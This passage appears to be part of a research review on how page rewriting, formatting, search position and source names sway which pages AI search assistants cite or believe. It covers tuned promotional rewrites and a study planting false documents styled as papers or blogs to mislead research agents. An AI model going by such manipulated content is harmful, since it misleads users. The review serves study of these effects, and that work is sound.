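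The two papers also used different models. *What Generative Search Engines Like and How to Optimize Web Content Cooperatively* (Wu, Zhong and colleagues, 2025) partly tests whether that matters. It repeated the nine methods on the same test questions and pages as *GEO*, with a newer model, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite, writing the answers. The table shows its results beside the original ones and those for web questions in *C-SEO Bench*.

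| Rewriting method | Share of answer, GPT-3.5 Turbo | Share of answer, Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | Places gained, GPT-4o mini |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 19.3% | 19.4% | – |
| Add quotations | 27.2% | 23.1% | 0.00 |
| Add statistics | 25.2% | 19.9% | −0.53 |
| Improve fluency | 24.7% | 23.7% | 0.03 |
| Cite sources | 24.6% | 21.5% | 0.03 |
| Use technical terms | 22.7% | 21.2% | 0.01 |
| Simplify the language | 22.0% | 20.9% | 0.02 |
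| Sound authoritative | 21.3% | 22.1% | −0.04 |
| Use unusual words | 20.5% | 19.2% | −0.07 |
| Repeat keywords | 17.7% | 18.1% | not tested |

With Gemini, the gain from quotations halved and the gain from statistics almost disappeared, so some of the original results were specific to the older model or to the model that did the rewriting. But improving fluency still raised a page's share by more than four points, while in *C-SEO Bench* it had almost no effect on the order of citations. This fits the explanation that the results differ because the studies use different measures. Scoring the same answers both ways would test this properly and take little extra work, but none of the three papers reports doing so.

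The results of the two experiments in the previous section differ in the same way. Editing a page seems to change how much of an answer cites it more easily than it changes the page's place in the order.

### What AutoGEO learned

Wu and colleagues also built a method of their own, AutoGEO, which tries to learn what a search assistant favours:

1. For each question, it takes the two retrieved pages whose shares of the answer differ most.
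2. A Gemini model explains why the assistant probably preferred the winner.
3. Gemini models turn thousands of these explanations into a short list of rules.
4. Gemini 2.5 Pro rewrites a page to follow the rules.

The gains were much larger than those of the older methods. Each cell shows a page's average share of the answer before and after the rewrite.

| Questions | Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite | GPT-4o mini | Claude 3 Haiku |
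|---|---|---|---|
| Research questions | 20.2% → 43.8% | 19.5% → 35.5% | 20.2% → 30.5% |
| Test questions from *GEO* | 19.4% → 34.9% | 20.7% → 26.7% | 19.3% → 22.3% |
| Shopping questions | 18.3% → 34.1% | 18.3% → 30.6% | 20.7% → 23.5% |

GPT-4o mini is one of the two models tested in *C-SEO Bench*, so the weak results there don't mean that how a page is written has no effect on the model.

For research questions with Gemini, AutoGEO produced 15 distinct rules. Most of them concern content:

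| What the rule concerns | Rules |
|---|---|
| Content | Cite credible sources; cover the whole topic; be accurate; be current; explain causes; give specific evidence; include other viewpoints; stay on topic; be understandable without outside links; give actionable steps |
| Wording | Keep a neutral tone; be clear and concise; avoid errors |
| Order | Put the main conclusion first |
| Formatting | Use clear headings, lists and paragraphs |

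The rules are poor evidence that assistants favour headings and lists, or that they give more weight to content, because the prompts partly supplied the rules. The prompt for the second step instructs Gemini to consider whether a page is well structured, "e.g., with headings, lists", and also mentions completeness, accuracy and concision. The next prompt gives the use of clear headings and lists as an example of a rule. So the formatting rule might well have appeared whatever the assistants favoured. Gemini also wrote the explanations for all three assistants, which may be one reason their rules overlapped by 79% to 84%.

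Wu and colleagues also tried rewriting pages with one rule at a time, and every rule brought some gain. But this test doesn't isolate the effect of each rule, because the rewriting prompt also invites the model to use any other technique that would help the page rank higher. A rewrite under the headings rule, for example, could change the content too.

Their checks on content have a similar gap. They measure how many of the original page's main points survive and whether the new version contradicts any, but not whether it adds anything. Gemini 2.5 Pro could have added facts or explanations that the original page lacked, in which case the page might deserve its extra citations. Rewriting also risked dropping or contradicting the original points. To train a smaller rewriting model, the researchers kept only rewrites that raised visibility, preserved more than 80% of the main points and contradicted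 none, which left 4,976 examples from 10,000 documents.

### An attempt to change only the structure

Yu and colleagues came closer to testing form separately from content by restructuring existing articles. Their targets for a page were three to five levels of headings, paragraphs of 150 to 300 words, 25% to 35% of the content in lists, tables or code, and emphasis on 5% to 10% of the words.

Researchers mean different things by "structure". Selvam and Ghosh's structured pages had short paragraphs, while Yu and colleagues merge short paragraphs because they believe chunks under 150 words lower the chance of citation. Both teams found some benefit from structure, but a publisher couldn't follow both approaches.

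The relative gain in citation rate was 14.0% for Perplexity and Phind, 19.7% for ChatGPT and Claude, and 19.2% for Google's and Microsoft's AI search. The last figure is hard to reconcile with Google's advice that website owners don't need to rewrite pages for AI systems. Google has its own reasons to discourage people from optimising for its search engine, but I wouldn't put much weight on the 19.2% either, given the doubts about how these products found the edited articles.

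The breakdown by type of edit is also odd. The losses from leaving out each of the three groups of edits add up to exactly the total gain of 7.8 points. Yu and colleagues take this to mean that the groups work independently. Even if they do, random variation in the answers would normally keep the figures from matching exactly.

### Rewritten pages on the live web

Kong and colleagues tested much newer assistants with real web pages. They published six versions of a web page for each fictional product, one original and five rewritten with different GEO methods, then asked ChatGPT with GPT-6, Gemini 3.6 and Grok to open the pages and rank the products. Because the assistants already had the page addresses, the study measures which products they recommend, not whether they would find the pages through search or cite them. The researchers also rewrote the customer reviews, which an honest seller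 can't do.

ChatGPT ranked the original version first for only 2.5% of the products, and the original's average rank was 5.3 out of six. It ranked the version produced by a method called CORE first for 76.3%. Kong and colleagues had tuned CORE's text using ChatGPT's rankings, so its success with ChatGPT isn't surprising, but Gemini and Grok also ranked it first most often.

Claude Sonnet 5.5, which received the same text directly through the API, did nearly the opposite, ranking the original first for 44.9% of the products and giving CORE an average rank of 5.6. Three other large models that received the text directly ranked the versions much as ChatGPT did, so the lack of a live web search doesn't seem to explain Claude's choices. Perhaps Claude tends to rank promotional text lower, though the study wasn't designed to test this. A rewrite that ranks first with one current assistant can still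 rank far down the list with another.

The made-up statistics are worrying here too. On ChatGPT, the versions with added statistics all contained unsupported numbers, yet their average rank was 3.2, well ahead of the originals.

### What live audits can and can't show

Most GEO studies start from a fixed set of retrieved pages, as *Query Implied Generative Engine Optimization* (2026) points out, so they miss any effect that rewriting a page has on whether a search finds it. According to *Optimizing Visibility in Generative Engines*, edits that help a page once the assistant has it can also make it harder to retrieve. The survey reports low confidence that any honest form of GEO durably helps people find a page across several AI search engines.

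Audits of live products cover the whole process, from search to citation, but they observe pages without changing them. In *Source Coverage and Citation Bias in LLM-based vs. Traditional Search Engines*, Zhang, Ye and colleagues (2025) sent 55,936 queries to six AI search products, including ChatGPT, Gemini and Perplexity, and to Google and Bing. The AI products cited 4.3 pages per answer on average, while the traditional engines listed 10.3. Of all the websites returned, 37% appeared only in the AI results.

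They then compared features of 10,000 pages from each side and concluded that AI search favours more structured and readable pages. Pages from the AI products averaged 7 semantic HTML tags (code that marks parts of a page, such as an article or a menu) against 6 for the other pages, and their code was nested 16 levels deep against 15. Differences this small can be statistically significant with samples this large. Both measures also describe a page's code, most of which never reaches the model.

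The readability gap is larger, with average scores of 24.2 and 12.3 on a scale where higher means easier. Both scores indicate difficult text, and the two distributions still overlap heavily.

A bigger problem is that Zhang, Ye and colleagues compared the cited pages with results from Google and Bing, not with pages the assistant had read and left out. An AI product that sends different queries will get different pages, so the gap could arise before the assistant chooses which pages to cite. The researchers also trained a classifier to tell websites that appeared only in AI results from those that appeared only in traditional ones. It relied most on a website's traffic rank, its number of outgoing links and whether its address ended in ".com". Headings and lists weren't among its inputs, so it can't show whether they matter less than these features.

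*From Citation Selection to Citation Absorption* (2026) separates two outcomes that most audits combine. Selection is whether a product chooses a page as a source, and absorption is whether the page then contributes wording, evidence, structure or facts to the answer. The study covers 602 prompts on ChatGPT, Google's AI search and Perplexity, and records 72 features of the cited pages. Putting a page in question-and-answer form was not enough to increase absorption, which agrees with Chen and Koudas's comparison of pages on the same website.

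Recording more features doesn't solve the problem that formatting is correlated with other properties of a page. Someone asking how to change a tyre needs a page with numbered steps, and the assistant will cite such a page because it contains the steps. Lists would then be correlated with citations even if the assistant had no preference for lists.

Comparing only pages that the assistant retrieved can create a bias in the other direction. Suppose a search returns a page only if it answers the question very well or has headings that match the query. Retrieved pages without matching headings must then have very good answers, so the assistant will cite them often. Headings would look useless or even harmful in the data, although they helped other pages get retrieved and the assistant might favour them too.

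A large publisher could avoid most of these problems by adding headings and lists to a random half of a few hundred of its pages, without changing the wording, and comparing the two halves' citations over the following weeks. It would also need the assistant's search logs to tell whether any gain came from the search returning the changed pages more often or from the assistant citing them more often once they were returned.

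## When sources contradict each other, does presentation decide which one is believed?

In most of the experiments so far, the competing pages agreed on the facts, so readers got much the same answer whichever page the assistant cited. When sources contradict each other, the reader gets a wrong answer if the assistant relies on the wrong one. For *Benchmarking LLM's Capability in Reasoning over Conflicting Web References*, Yuan, Kong and colleagues (2026) collected 1,814 real questions with almost ten web passages each. For 57.2% of the questions, the passages explicitly contradicted each other. They built the collection to study disagreement, so the share among ordinary searches is probably lower.

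Presentation seems to affect which source a model believes, but the effect doesn't look like a simple preference for structure. In the largest test of formats, models mostly believed plain text over tables and infoboxes. Newer research agents accepted a false conclusion most often when it was written as a scientific paper.

### Citing a page without believing it

When sources disagree, an answer may cite a source without fully endorsing it. *Data-Void Exploits in Web-Searching LLMs* (2026) therefore calls a citation "clear" if the answer uses the source without reservation, and "flagged" if the answer adds a warning, for example that no other source confirms the claim. Counting citations doesn't distinguish the two. If formatting made an assistant drop its warnings about a doubtful page, the page's citation count could stay the same while readers became more likely to be misled.

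A model can also cite different evidence and still reach the same decision. *Not as Sweet by Another Name* (2026) gave AI document-processing systems the same content in four file formats, including plain text, CSV and JSON, and compared the evidence they cited. In 36.44% of the cases where the evidence changed enough to break the paper's consistency rule, the decision stayed the same. The systems were choosing evidence from within documents, not between rival web pages, so this is only an analogy for search.

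The main experiments on conflicting sources measure belief, by checking whose answer the model repeats.

### Relevance beat style in 2024

Wan, Wallace and Klein (2024), in *What Evidence Do Language Models Find Convincing?*, had GPT-4 write contested yes-or-no questions, such as whether aspartame is linked to cancer. They searched Google for pages on both sides and took the most relevant passage of up to 512 tokens from each page. A model then read one "yes" passage and one "no" passage and had to answer the question in one word, using only those two passages.

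They repeated this with many pairs, in both orders. A passage's win rate is the share of its trials in which the model gave that passage's answer. For example, a "yes" passage paired with six "no" passages in both orders has twelve trials. If the model answers "yes" in nine, the passage's win rate is 75%.

The researchers first looked for features that correlated with a high win rate. Readability and the number of different words had no correlation with winning in any of the five models. Positive tone and how predictable the wording was had small effects, which varied between models. The similarity between the passage and the question correlated strongly with winning in every model except GPT-4. That exception could be important because GPT-4 was the strongest of the five, but its analysis had only 38 passages, compared with 242 for Llama 2, so a real correlation would have been easy to miss.

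Next, they edited the "yes" passages and measured how the win rates changed. As a control, they added "Thanks for reading!" to the end of a passage, which shouldn't make it more convincing. Compared with that control, adding scientific references or making the text more neutral, technical or confident had no effect or lowered the win rate. But a passage won much more often when the researchers added a line at the top that gave no evidence and only stated that the passage was about the question.

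Wan and colleagues conclude that models rely too much on relevance and ignore signs of credibility that people use. I would trust the claim about relevance more than the one about credibility, because some of the style edits also changed the content. In one example, a passage recommends checking strange requests by landline. The "more objective" version drops that advice and adds a claim about hackers that isn't in the printed original. If the edits often removed arguments, the edited passages may have lost because their content was less persuasive. One of the relevance edits has a similar problem, since it added a sentence stating the answer outright. The relevance edit that added a line at the top avoids this problem, so it is better evidence.

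*MillStone* (2025), a benchmark of how open-minded models are, argues that the prompts in this study weren't neutral and may have strongly biased the answers. That is a good reason not to measure a model's opinions this way. The objection matters less when comparing edits, because the control passages came with the same prompt.

Wan and colleagues' result for confident wording may not conflict with the two-page contests of Vishwakarma and colleagues, where confident texts beat extremely cautious ones. Wan and colleagues compared confident text with the web page's original wording, and heavy hedging may hurt a source even if extra confidence doesn't help it. The studies also measured different outcomes, since one recorded which source was cited first and the other recorded which was believed.

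Wan and colleagues did not test formatting directly, because they left out page headings, dates and addresses. But a heading that repeats the user's question would closely resemble the line they added at the top, so it might also make a model more likely to adopt that page's answer when sources conflict.

They also left out visual features such as colour and layout, which could influence an assistant that looks at the page itself. *How do Visual Attributes Influence Web Agents?* tests this for agents browsing a website, but it measures which item they click, not which claim they believe.

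### The same facts as text, table, infobox or graph

*Format as a Prior* (Liu, Xu and colleagues, 2025) reports the most detailed test of format's effect when sources conflict. The test paired each of 4,000 factual claims with three false alternatives, which gave 12,000 contradictory pairs. Each claim in a pair had a passage supporting it. In one pair, a politician named Marie-France de Rose was a member of the European Parliament in one passage and a provincial deputy in Barcelona in the other.

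GPT-4o mini converted passages into three other formats:

- a table in the markup that Wikipedia uses
- an infobox, the summary of key facts beside a Wikipedia article, with lines such as "studio = Studio Ghibli"
- a knowledge graph, a list of three-part facts such as "(Grave of the Fireflies, has_studio, Studio Ghibli)"

The researchers checked 600 conversions by hand and found that 98.7% kept the facts. They then gave ten models, GPT-4o mini and nine open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, two contradictory sources in different formats and random order. To stop a model from answering from memory, they asked it each question 16 times without sources and kept only the questions for which it never gave the true answer.

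An answer could side with the first source, side with the second or acknowledge both. The paper uses two measures. The dual coverage rate (DCR) is the share of answers that acknowledge both claims. The format preference ratio (FPR) is the share of the remaining answers that side with the source in a particular format.

In one test with GPT-4o mini, 333 answers sided with the infobox, 1,353 sided with the plain text and 179 acknowledged both:

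$$\text{DCR} = \frac{179}{333 + 1353 + 179} \approx 9.6\% \qquad \text{FPR} = \frac{333}{333 + 1353} \approx 19.8\%$$

So the model rarely mentioned the contradiction, and when it took a side, it chose the infobox only about one time in five.

### Models rarely mentioned the contradiction

The ten models acknowledged both claims in 3% to 24% of their answers across the mixed-format pairs, compared with 11% to 44% when both sources were plain text. Liu and colleagues conclude that mixing formats makes models overlook one of the sources.

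These low rates are partly a result of the prompt, which told the models to answer concisely. An assistant with room for a full paragraph would probably mention disagreements more often. The prompt doesn't explain the drop from plain text to mixed formats, and mixing formats may not fully explain it either. Gemma 2 27B acknowledged both claims in 46% of cases when an infobox contradicted a table, compared with 44% for two plain texts and 14% for an infobox and plain text. Perhaps this model overlooks a source mainly when the other one contains much more information. Most of the other models acknowledged both claims less often for an infobox and a table than for two plain texts, so format probably matters as well.

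Reporting the disagreement was arguably the best answer available, because the models had one source for each claim and no other information about which was true. If a model gives one claim without mentioning the conflict, the user has no reason to check it.

### Plain text usually won, but the rankings of formats differ

In the first of two main comparisons, GPT-4o mini converted passages with no limit on the number of facts. In the second, the text and the competing structured source had matching factual entries. The table shows how often the models chose the structured source when they picked one of the two, averaged over the ten models. The first column comes from the paper's raw counts.

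| Format competing with plain text | Unrestricted conversion | Matched facts |
|---|---|---|
| Knowledge graph | 51.0% | 33.6% |
| Infobox | 28.5% | 23.5% |
| Table | 27.3% | 39.8% |

Tables ranked lowest in the first comparison but highest in the second. Knowledge graphs tied with plain text in the first comparison and clearly lost in the second. The paper calls text and graphs the favoured formats in one place and tables the most competitive structured format in another, without reconciling the two rankings.

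The number of facts is a likely reason for the difference. The prompt for graphs was to give all the factual relationships in a passage, while the prompt for infoboxes was to summarize the key ones. In the paper's examples about de Rose, the graph has ten facts and the table has a single row with four cells. Adding facts helped in a separate test, where GPT-4o mini chose a table with four facts over plain text 23.5% of the time and one with twelve facts 38.9% of the time. If so, matching the facts would remove an advantage for graphs and a disadvantage for tables, but it wouldn't explain why infoboxes also did worse.

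Converting a passage to another format can also remove what made it convincing. The text about the European Parliament quotes two politicians and appeals to official election results, but the graph keeps little of this beyond the vote total. The first comparison therefore compares a full argument with a summary. The comparison with matched facts is better evidence about format, and in it all ten models preferred text to both tables and infoboxes.

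This result is hard to reconcile with the idea that models simply favor structured sources. It also differs from Selvam and Ghosh's result, in which structured pages gained citation markers. But infoboxes and graphs aren't what people usually mean by a well-formatted web page. Reward models learned to score bold text and bullets inside ordinary prose higher, and *Format as a Prior* tested neither. A page with a heading and three bullets might still be believed over a page of paragraphs. The models tested are also weak by late-2026 standards, and small models may have more trouble reading Wikipedia's table markup than current assistants do.

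### Damaged markup cost a source only a little

The same study tested whether models distrust a source with broken formatting. The researchers replaced brackets, colons and other structural characters at random, with a probability of 45% or 90%, and left the facts unchanged. They report that the preference for structured sources "declines sharply" as the damage increases.

The raw counts show a fairly small decline. Averaged over the ten models, the share of one-sided answers that chose the structured source over plain text fell as follows:

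| Format | Intact | Heaviest damage |
|---|---|---|
| Table | 40.1% | 35.7% |
| Knowledge graph | 34.0% | 31.5% |
| Infobox | 23.0% | 20.7% |

The paper also claims that models consistently preferred the intact version when both sources had the same format. That holds for tables and infoboxes, but eight of the ten models chose the heavily damaged knowledge graph slightly more often than the intact one. A knowledge graph is a list of facts, which is probably still easy to read without its brackets, whereas a damaged table may not be. If so, the models were responding to how clear the text was rather than treating tidy formatting as a sign of quality.

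This suggests that messy markup alone won't usually make a model reject a publisher's page. A model may therefore rely on a source with visibly broken formatting, which is fine for readers when the facts are intact but less so when the broken formatting is a sign of a careless website.

### False conclusions written as papers, blogs and posts

The obvious experiment is to put a false claim on a page with good headings and bullets and the true claim on a plain page, then swap the formatting. No published study seems to have done this with current assistants, though two from 2026 come closest.

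*Assessing and Explaining the Persuadability of Large Language Models* (2026) had models, including GPT-5.1 and Claude Sonnet 4.5, judge opposing legal arguments. It found some evidence that the substance of an argument mattered, not only the rhetorical skill behind it. The effect was statistically significant in less than a third of the set-ups. Those set-ups covered eight models, including all four Claude models. The other models may also have responded to substance, since a test can miss a real effect, but the results mean we can't assume that newer models reliably put substance first.

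Zhu, Li and colleagues (2026), in *Is Deep Research Reliable?*, tested agents that run many searches and then write a long report. For each of 100 research tasks, they chose a false conclusion and had DeepSeek-V4 Pro write documents supporting it in the form of a scientific paper, a blog, a news article or a post. They added three of these documents to the real sources the agent could find, then measured how often the final report endorsed the false conclusion. Reports that only mentioned or refuted it didn't count, so the study measured belief rather than citation.

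| False documents written as | Six open-source set-ups, average | Gemini Deep Research |
|---|---|---|
| Scientific paper | 61.0% | 54% |
| Blog | 53.0% | 41% |
| News article | 44.0% | 34% |
| Post | 37.5% | 28% |

None of the six open-source set-ups reached the false conclusion without the false documents. In all six, papers were the most persuasive and posts the least. Gemini received the documents as supplied files rather than search results, which may have made them all more persuasive, but the order was the same.

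An assistant has good reason to trust papers more than posts in general. Oddly, blogs did better than news articles, though most people would rank news as more reliable. Since all the documents in this comparison carried the names of prestigious institutions, "blog" may have meant something like a research institute's blog. Or the agents may respond to detail and technical explanation, which blogs often have more of than news stories. For Gemini, the gap between blogs and news is only seven points on 100 tasks, so it could be chance.

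The comparison changes the whole genre of a document, including its content, tone and probably its length. A paper can describe methods and data, even invented ones, that a post has no room for. Zhu and colleagues therefore show that presentation in the broad sense can make a false claim more believable, but not how much headings or lists contribute. Wan and colleagues found that adding scientific references to an ordinary web page didn't help it, and their result may look different because a few references don't change the page's genre.

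Some of the cases weren't conflicts between sources. For some tasks, authoritative sources directly contradicted the false conclusion. For others, the false conclusion involved a method, event or result that didn't exist, so the agent may have found nothing that contradicted it. It is harder for an agent to notice that no other source mentions a result than to notice that one contradicts it.

The institution named on the document also affected the results, in line with the consistent ranking of sources that *Whose Facts Win?* (2026) found across 13 models. Timing had a larger effect than style. The open-source agents adopted the false conclusion in 40.5% of reports when they saw the documents before starting their research and 44.2% when they saw them during it. The rate was 85.5% when they saw the documents just before writing the final report, when they had fewer chances left to find something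 better.

The models could recognise the false documents. Zhu and colleagues had five models with web search check each document, and kept only those that all five classified as misleading. Three of those five models also powered the open-source agents. A model that could identify a document as misleading when asked only to check it could still endorse the document's conclusion when writing a report. Convincing presentation may matter most when the model isn't checking, which is probably most of the time in an ordinary search.

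## Do order and source names matter more than formatting?

Along with a page's text, an assistant sees where the page ranks in the search results and, usually, whose page it is. Neither cue is direct evidence about the information, so either could bias citations, as formatting might. In Zhu and colleagues' tests, for example, the institution named on a false document affected the results.

An assistant has better reason to rely on search order and source names than on bullets. Search engines try to put the most relevant pages first, and well-known publishers have often earned their reputations, so an assistant that favours top results and famous names may be citing better pages. The most useful studies therefore move a page in the list or change the source named on it, while leaving its content alone. Moving the page can reveal a position effect, a change in how the assistant treats a source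 that comes only from its place in the list. Changing the name can reveal a source preference, where the assistant favours a page because of the site, publisher or author named on it.

### The top result and the fifth

In the archived searches that Selvam and Ghosh collected, GPT-5.4 cited 85.1% of the pages that first appeared at the top of a result list. The rate fell to 66.0% for second place, 54.0% for third, 49.8% for fourth and 42.8% for fifth. These rates alone don't show that moving a page from fifth to first would double its chance of being cited.

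The effect of position is hard to isolate because the search engine chose the order. If someone asks about the fee for Global Entry, a page that explains the fee will probably rank first for that reason, and the assistant will cite it for the same reason. Position and citation would then be correlated even if the assistant ignored position. The assistant also wrote the search queries, so the top result tends to match what it was looking for.

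To test the effect of order, the researchers swapped the two competing pages in each pair and left the rest of the conversation unchanged. The model received no rank numbers or relevance scores, so only the order of the text changed. GPT-5.4 cited the target page 7.9 percentage points more often when it came first (95% interval 1.1 to 14.9), but this result was not significant after correction for multiple tests (p = 0.350). In a further 56 held-out pairs, which used the original page text, the difference was 0.0 points (−5.4 to 5.4).

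The observed gap of 42.3 points is for a move of four places, but the swaps moved a page by two places on average, so comparing that gap with 7.9 points exaggerates the contrast. Applying the observed citation rates to the swaps in the main test gives an expected gap of about 20 points. Both intervals lie below that, so order can't explain the whole gap and may explain none of it. The two results are compatible, since a true effect of a few points would fit both.

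Swaps over longer distances might have a larger effect. In the main test, the effect was −3.3 points for swaps of one place, about 13 points for two or three places, and 30.0 points for four. But only ten pairs in that test were four places apart, and the nine such pairs in the held-out set showed no effect on average.

The Global Entry pair from the first section was one of those ten. GPT-5.4 gave the target one marker whenever it was first and none when it was fifth, in both the prose and structured versions. US Customs and Border Protection published both pages, so the publisher's name can't explain the difference. But GPT-5.4's citations also vary by chance, so one pair is weak evidence.

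### Order matters most between similar pages

Position effects look very large in the two-page contests run by Vishwakarma and colleagues. In all six models, the text listed first had odds of at least 1,795 to 1 of being cited first. In the same experiment, the odds ratios for structured over dense text were between 0.78 and 1.68.

These odds show how consistently a model chooses between near copies, but not how much less relevant a first-listed page could be and still be chosen. On-topic texts beat off-topic ones by extreme margins even though they were listed first in only half the trials, so relevance presumably outweighs order when the texts really differ.

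Puerto and colleagues found that input order had a large effect on citation order in tests with real product descriptions, web pages and news articles. They moved a randomly chosen document to a given place in the model's input and measured how many places earlier the answer cited it. The table shows the results for GPT-4o mini, with the best rewriting method for comparison.

| Change to the document | Retail | Games | Books | Web | News | Debates |
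|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Moved to first place | 2.77 | 1.89 | 1.60 | 0.87 | 0.70 | 1.54 |
| Moved to second place | 1.78 | 1.28 | 1.28 | 0.19 | 0.45 | 0.41 |
| Moved to third place | 0.67 | 0.57 | 0.48 | −0.22 | −0.01 | −0.37 |
| Moved to fifth place | −0.18 | −0.12 | −0.27 | −0.53 | −0.21 | −0.53 |
| Best rewriting method | 0.36 | 0.24 | 0.14 | 0.10 | 0.00 | 0.32 |

With Claude 3.5 Haiku, putting a document first gained it between 0.31 and 1.61 places, while no rewriting method gave a significant gain. Puerto and colleagues conclude that traditional search engine optimisation, which tries to raise a page's rank, still matters far more than rewriting for AI.

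That's probably right for the order of citations, but the comparison favours rank. Moving a random document in a list of ten to first place raises it by 4.5 places on average. Few publishers can achieve that, but anyone can rewrite a page.

Measuring the order of citations also favours rank. If a model works through its documents from top to bottom as it writes, it will cite them in roughly that order, even if their order doesn't affect which ones it cites. A page could then move up three places in the order of citations without becoming any more likely to be cited. This may be the main reason position looks so powerful here and so weak in the replayed searches, where the outcome was whether the answer cited the page at all.

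### Why position matters less with real search results

Order can also affect whether an answer is right. *Do RAG Systems Suffer From Positional Bias?* (Cuconasu, Filice and colleagues, 2025) tested this with four open models and short factual questions. The first test placed one relevant passage among four harmless irrelevant ones. Qwen 2.5 7B answered 82.7% of the questions correctly when the relevant passage was last, 80.8% when it was first and 79.0% to 79.9% when it was in between. Unlike the models in the two-page contests, this one did best when the relevant passage was last, closest to the question in the prompt.

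Real search results also contain passages that look relevant but don't have the answer. To measure how misleading a passage p is for a question q, the researchers gave a model only that passage and allowed it to decline to answer:

$$\text{DE}_q(p) = 1 - P(\text{no response} \mid q, p)$$

A passage counted as a hard distractor if this score was above 0.8. Adding one hard distractor to the list lowered accuracy by about six points, and the drop was larger in the positions where a relevant passage helped most.

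That explains why order mattered so little with real search results. When the search matched passages by meaning, the top ten included a hard distractor for more than 60% of the questions. Good and misleading passages both tended to rank highly, so putting the top results in the positions that most influence the model gave both kinds more weight. None of the orderings based on those positions did significantly better than a random shuffle. For Llama 3.3 70B, accuracy with the top five results stayed between 74.3% and 75.5% whatever the order.

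Selvam and Ghosh cite this work and *A Reality Check on Context Utilisation for Retrieval-Augmented Generation* (2024) as evidence that position effects shrink in realistic conditions. But these effects cancel out in accuracy averaged over many questions. An individual publisher could still gain citations from a better position, even if another publisher's misleading page gains just as often.

Constructed tests probably show larger position effects for several reasons. They often use sources that are almost interchangeable, so a slight preference for the first one can decide every trial. Some also produce answers with a single citation, so citing one page excludes the others. In the replayed searches, a typical answer cited six documents, so both pages in a pair could be cited whichever came first. No study has varied these conditions one at a time, so we don't know which matters most.

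Search rank still matters even if position within the results has only a small effect. Each archived search returned five pages, so a page in sixth place never reached the model. Chen and Koudas attribute most of the variation in their data to retrieval rather than to the writing of the answer.

### Which websites agents prefer

Source names have a clearer effect. *Source Preference in the Wild* (Song, Park et al., 2026) studied 12 agent models that searched the web for products, accommodation or academic papers and selected the best results. The models included GPT-5.6 Luna, Gemini 3.7 Flash and DeepSeek V4 Flash, but no version of Claude. The agents handled 4,822 requests, and each search returned up to ten items, each with a title, some text and a web address.

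Each request had requirements, such as a colour and a maximum price. A separate model judged which requirements each item met, without seeing the item's source. The researchers then paired items from different websites that met exactly the same requirements. They also showed each list in every rotation, so every item appeared once in each position and order couldn't favour a website.

To summarise thousands of pairs, they used a version of the Bradley-Terry model that allows ties. Each website s gets a rating βₛ, with the average website at zero, and a constant ν reflects how often the agent selects both items or neither. The preference score is

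$$\tau_s = \frac{e^{\beta_s} - 1}{e^{\beta_s} + 1 + \nu e^{\beta_s/2}}$$

The score is the expected difference between how often the agent selects this website and how often it selects an average one. For example, a rating of 0.5 with ν = 2 gives a score of about 0.12, or 12 percentage points.

All 12 models preferred some websites and avoided others in every domain. Among the four most common websites in each domain, 110 of the 144 combinations of model and website showed a significant preference. The median score was 15 points for preferred websites and −18 points for avoided ones. The models mostly agreed. All 12 preferred Walmart but only two preferred Target, and ten preferred Booking.com while half avoided Expedia.

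Song and colleagues next compared pairs of items in which one met exactly one fewer requirement than the other, and counted the cases where the agent selected only one of the two. When the worse item came from a preferred website and the better one from an avoided website, the agent selected the worse item a median of 68% of the time. In the reverse case, the figure was 2%. When the agent neither clearly preferred nor avoided either website, it was 19%.

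The website's name may not cause all of the gap between 68% and 2%. The researchers used the same runs to label websites as preferred or avoided and to calculate these figures. If a website's listings have clearer descriptions or better prices that the requirements don't capture, the agent will select them more often in both analyses. The model judging the requirements also made some mistakes, though it agreed with people about as well as people agreed with each other. These figures show how often an agent passes over an apparently better item, but measuring the effect of the name itself requires a different test.

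### Changing only the name

Song and colleagues ran two such tests. They hid the web addresses and masked the website names in the same result lists, then restored them. Restoring them raised preferred websites' average score by 5.8 points and lowered avoided websites' average score by 5.9. In most models, the web address alone produced over 80% of the change.

In the other test, the agent chose between two items that met the same requirements, one from a preferred website and one from an avoided website. The researchers then swapped the displayed sources but left each item's title and text unchanged, and showed the pair in both orders. The table shows how much more often six of the models chose an item when it carried the preferred name.

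| Model | Shopping | Accommodation | Academic papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.6 Luna | +27.0 | +20.1 | +14.1 |
| Gemini 3.7 Flash | +38.5 | +13.3 (unclear) | +13.5 |
| DeepSeek V4 Flash | +26.5 | +11.8 | +9.7 |
| GLM-5.3 Flash | +25.8 | +12.7 | +10.4 |
| Qwen3.5-27B | +43.7 | +8.6 | +15.0 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | +64.7 | +14.9 | +21.4 |

Across all 12 models and three domains, the differences were all positive, ranging from 2.5 to 64.7 points. A difference of 27 points means a model chose the preferred name 63.5% of the time and the avoided name 36.5%. For Llama 4 Maverick's shopping choices, the split was about 82% to 18%.

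This is good evidence that the name itself changes choices. But the test used names that each model already favoured or avoided, so the effect would probably be smaller for two randomly chosen websites. The agents were also picking items for a user rather than citing pages to support a claim. Choosing academic papers is the closest task to citation, and the effects there were smaller, between 8.8 and 21.4 points.

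Khan, Amani and colleagues (2026), in *In Agents We Trust, but Who Do Agents Trust?*, found similar preferences in 12 mostly small models. They attached different outlets to news stories with the same meaning and asked which story had higher journalistic standards. Judging journalistic standards naturally involves the outlet's reputation, so a preference there isn't surprising. Their test with real news is more convincing. For each of 3,855 events, a model picked one of three articles, one each from a left-leaning, a centrist and a right-leaning outlet. Swapping the outlets' names noticeably changed which articles the larger models picked.

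### News outlets and citations

Dai, Cao and colleagues (2025), in *Media Source Matters More Than Content*, measured citations directly. They gave five models 1,340 questions about news events from 2024, each with one passage from a left-leaning outlet and one from a right-leaning outlet. The passages averaged 89 words on both sides, and human annotators found them equally relevant in 94% of a sample of pairs. The outcome was a citation preference index:

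$$\text{CPI} = \frac{C_{\text{left}} - C_{\text{right}}}{C_{\text{left}} + C_{\text{right}}} \times 100\%$$

where C is the number of citations to each side. All five models cited the left-leaning outlets more, with an index between 5.0 and 10.6. GPT-4o's 9.15 means that 54.6% of its citations went to the left-leaning outlet and 45.4% to the right-leaning one. The effect is fairly small for a single answer, though it could add up over millions of them.

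When the researchers removed the outlets' names, the index fell a lot but stayed slightly positive. When they swapped the names, it fell by about the same amount again, nearly reversing the original preference. So the models were responding mostly to the names. Six ordinary retrieval methods, which rank passages by how well they match the question, showed much smaller preferences in either direction.

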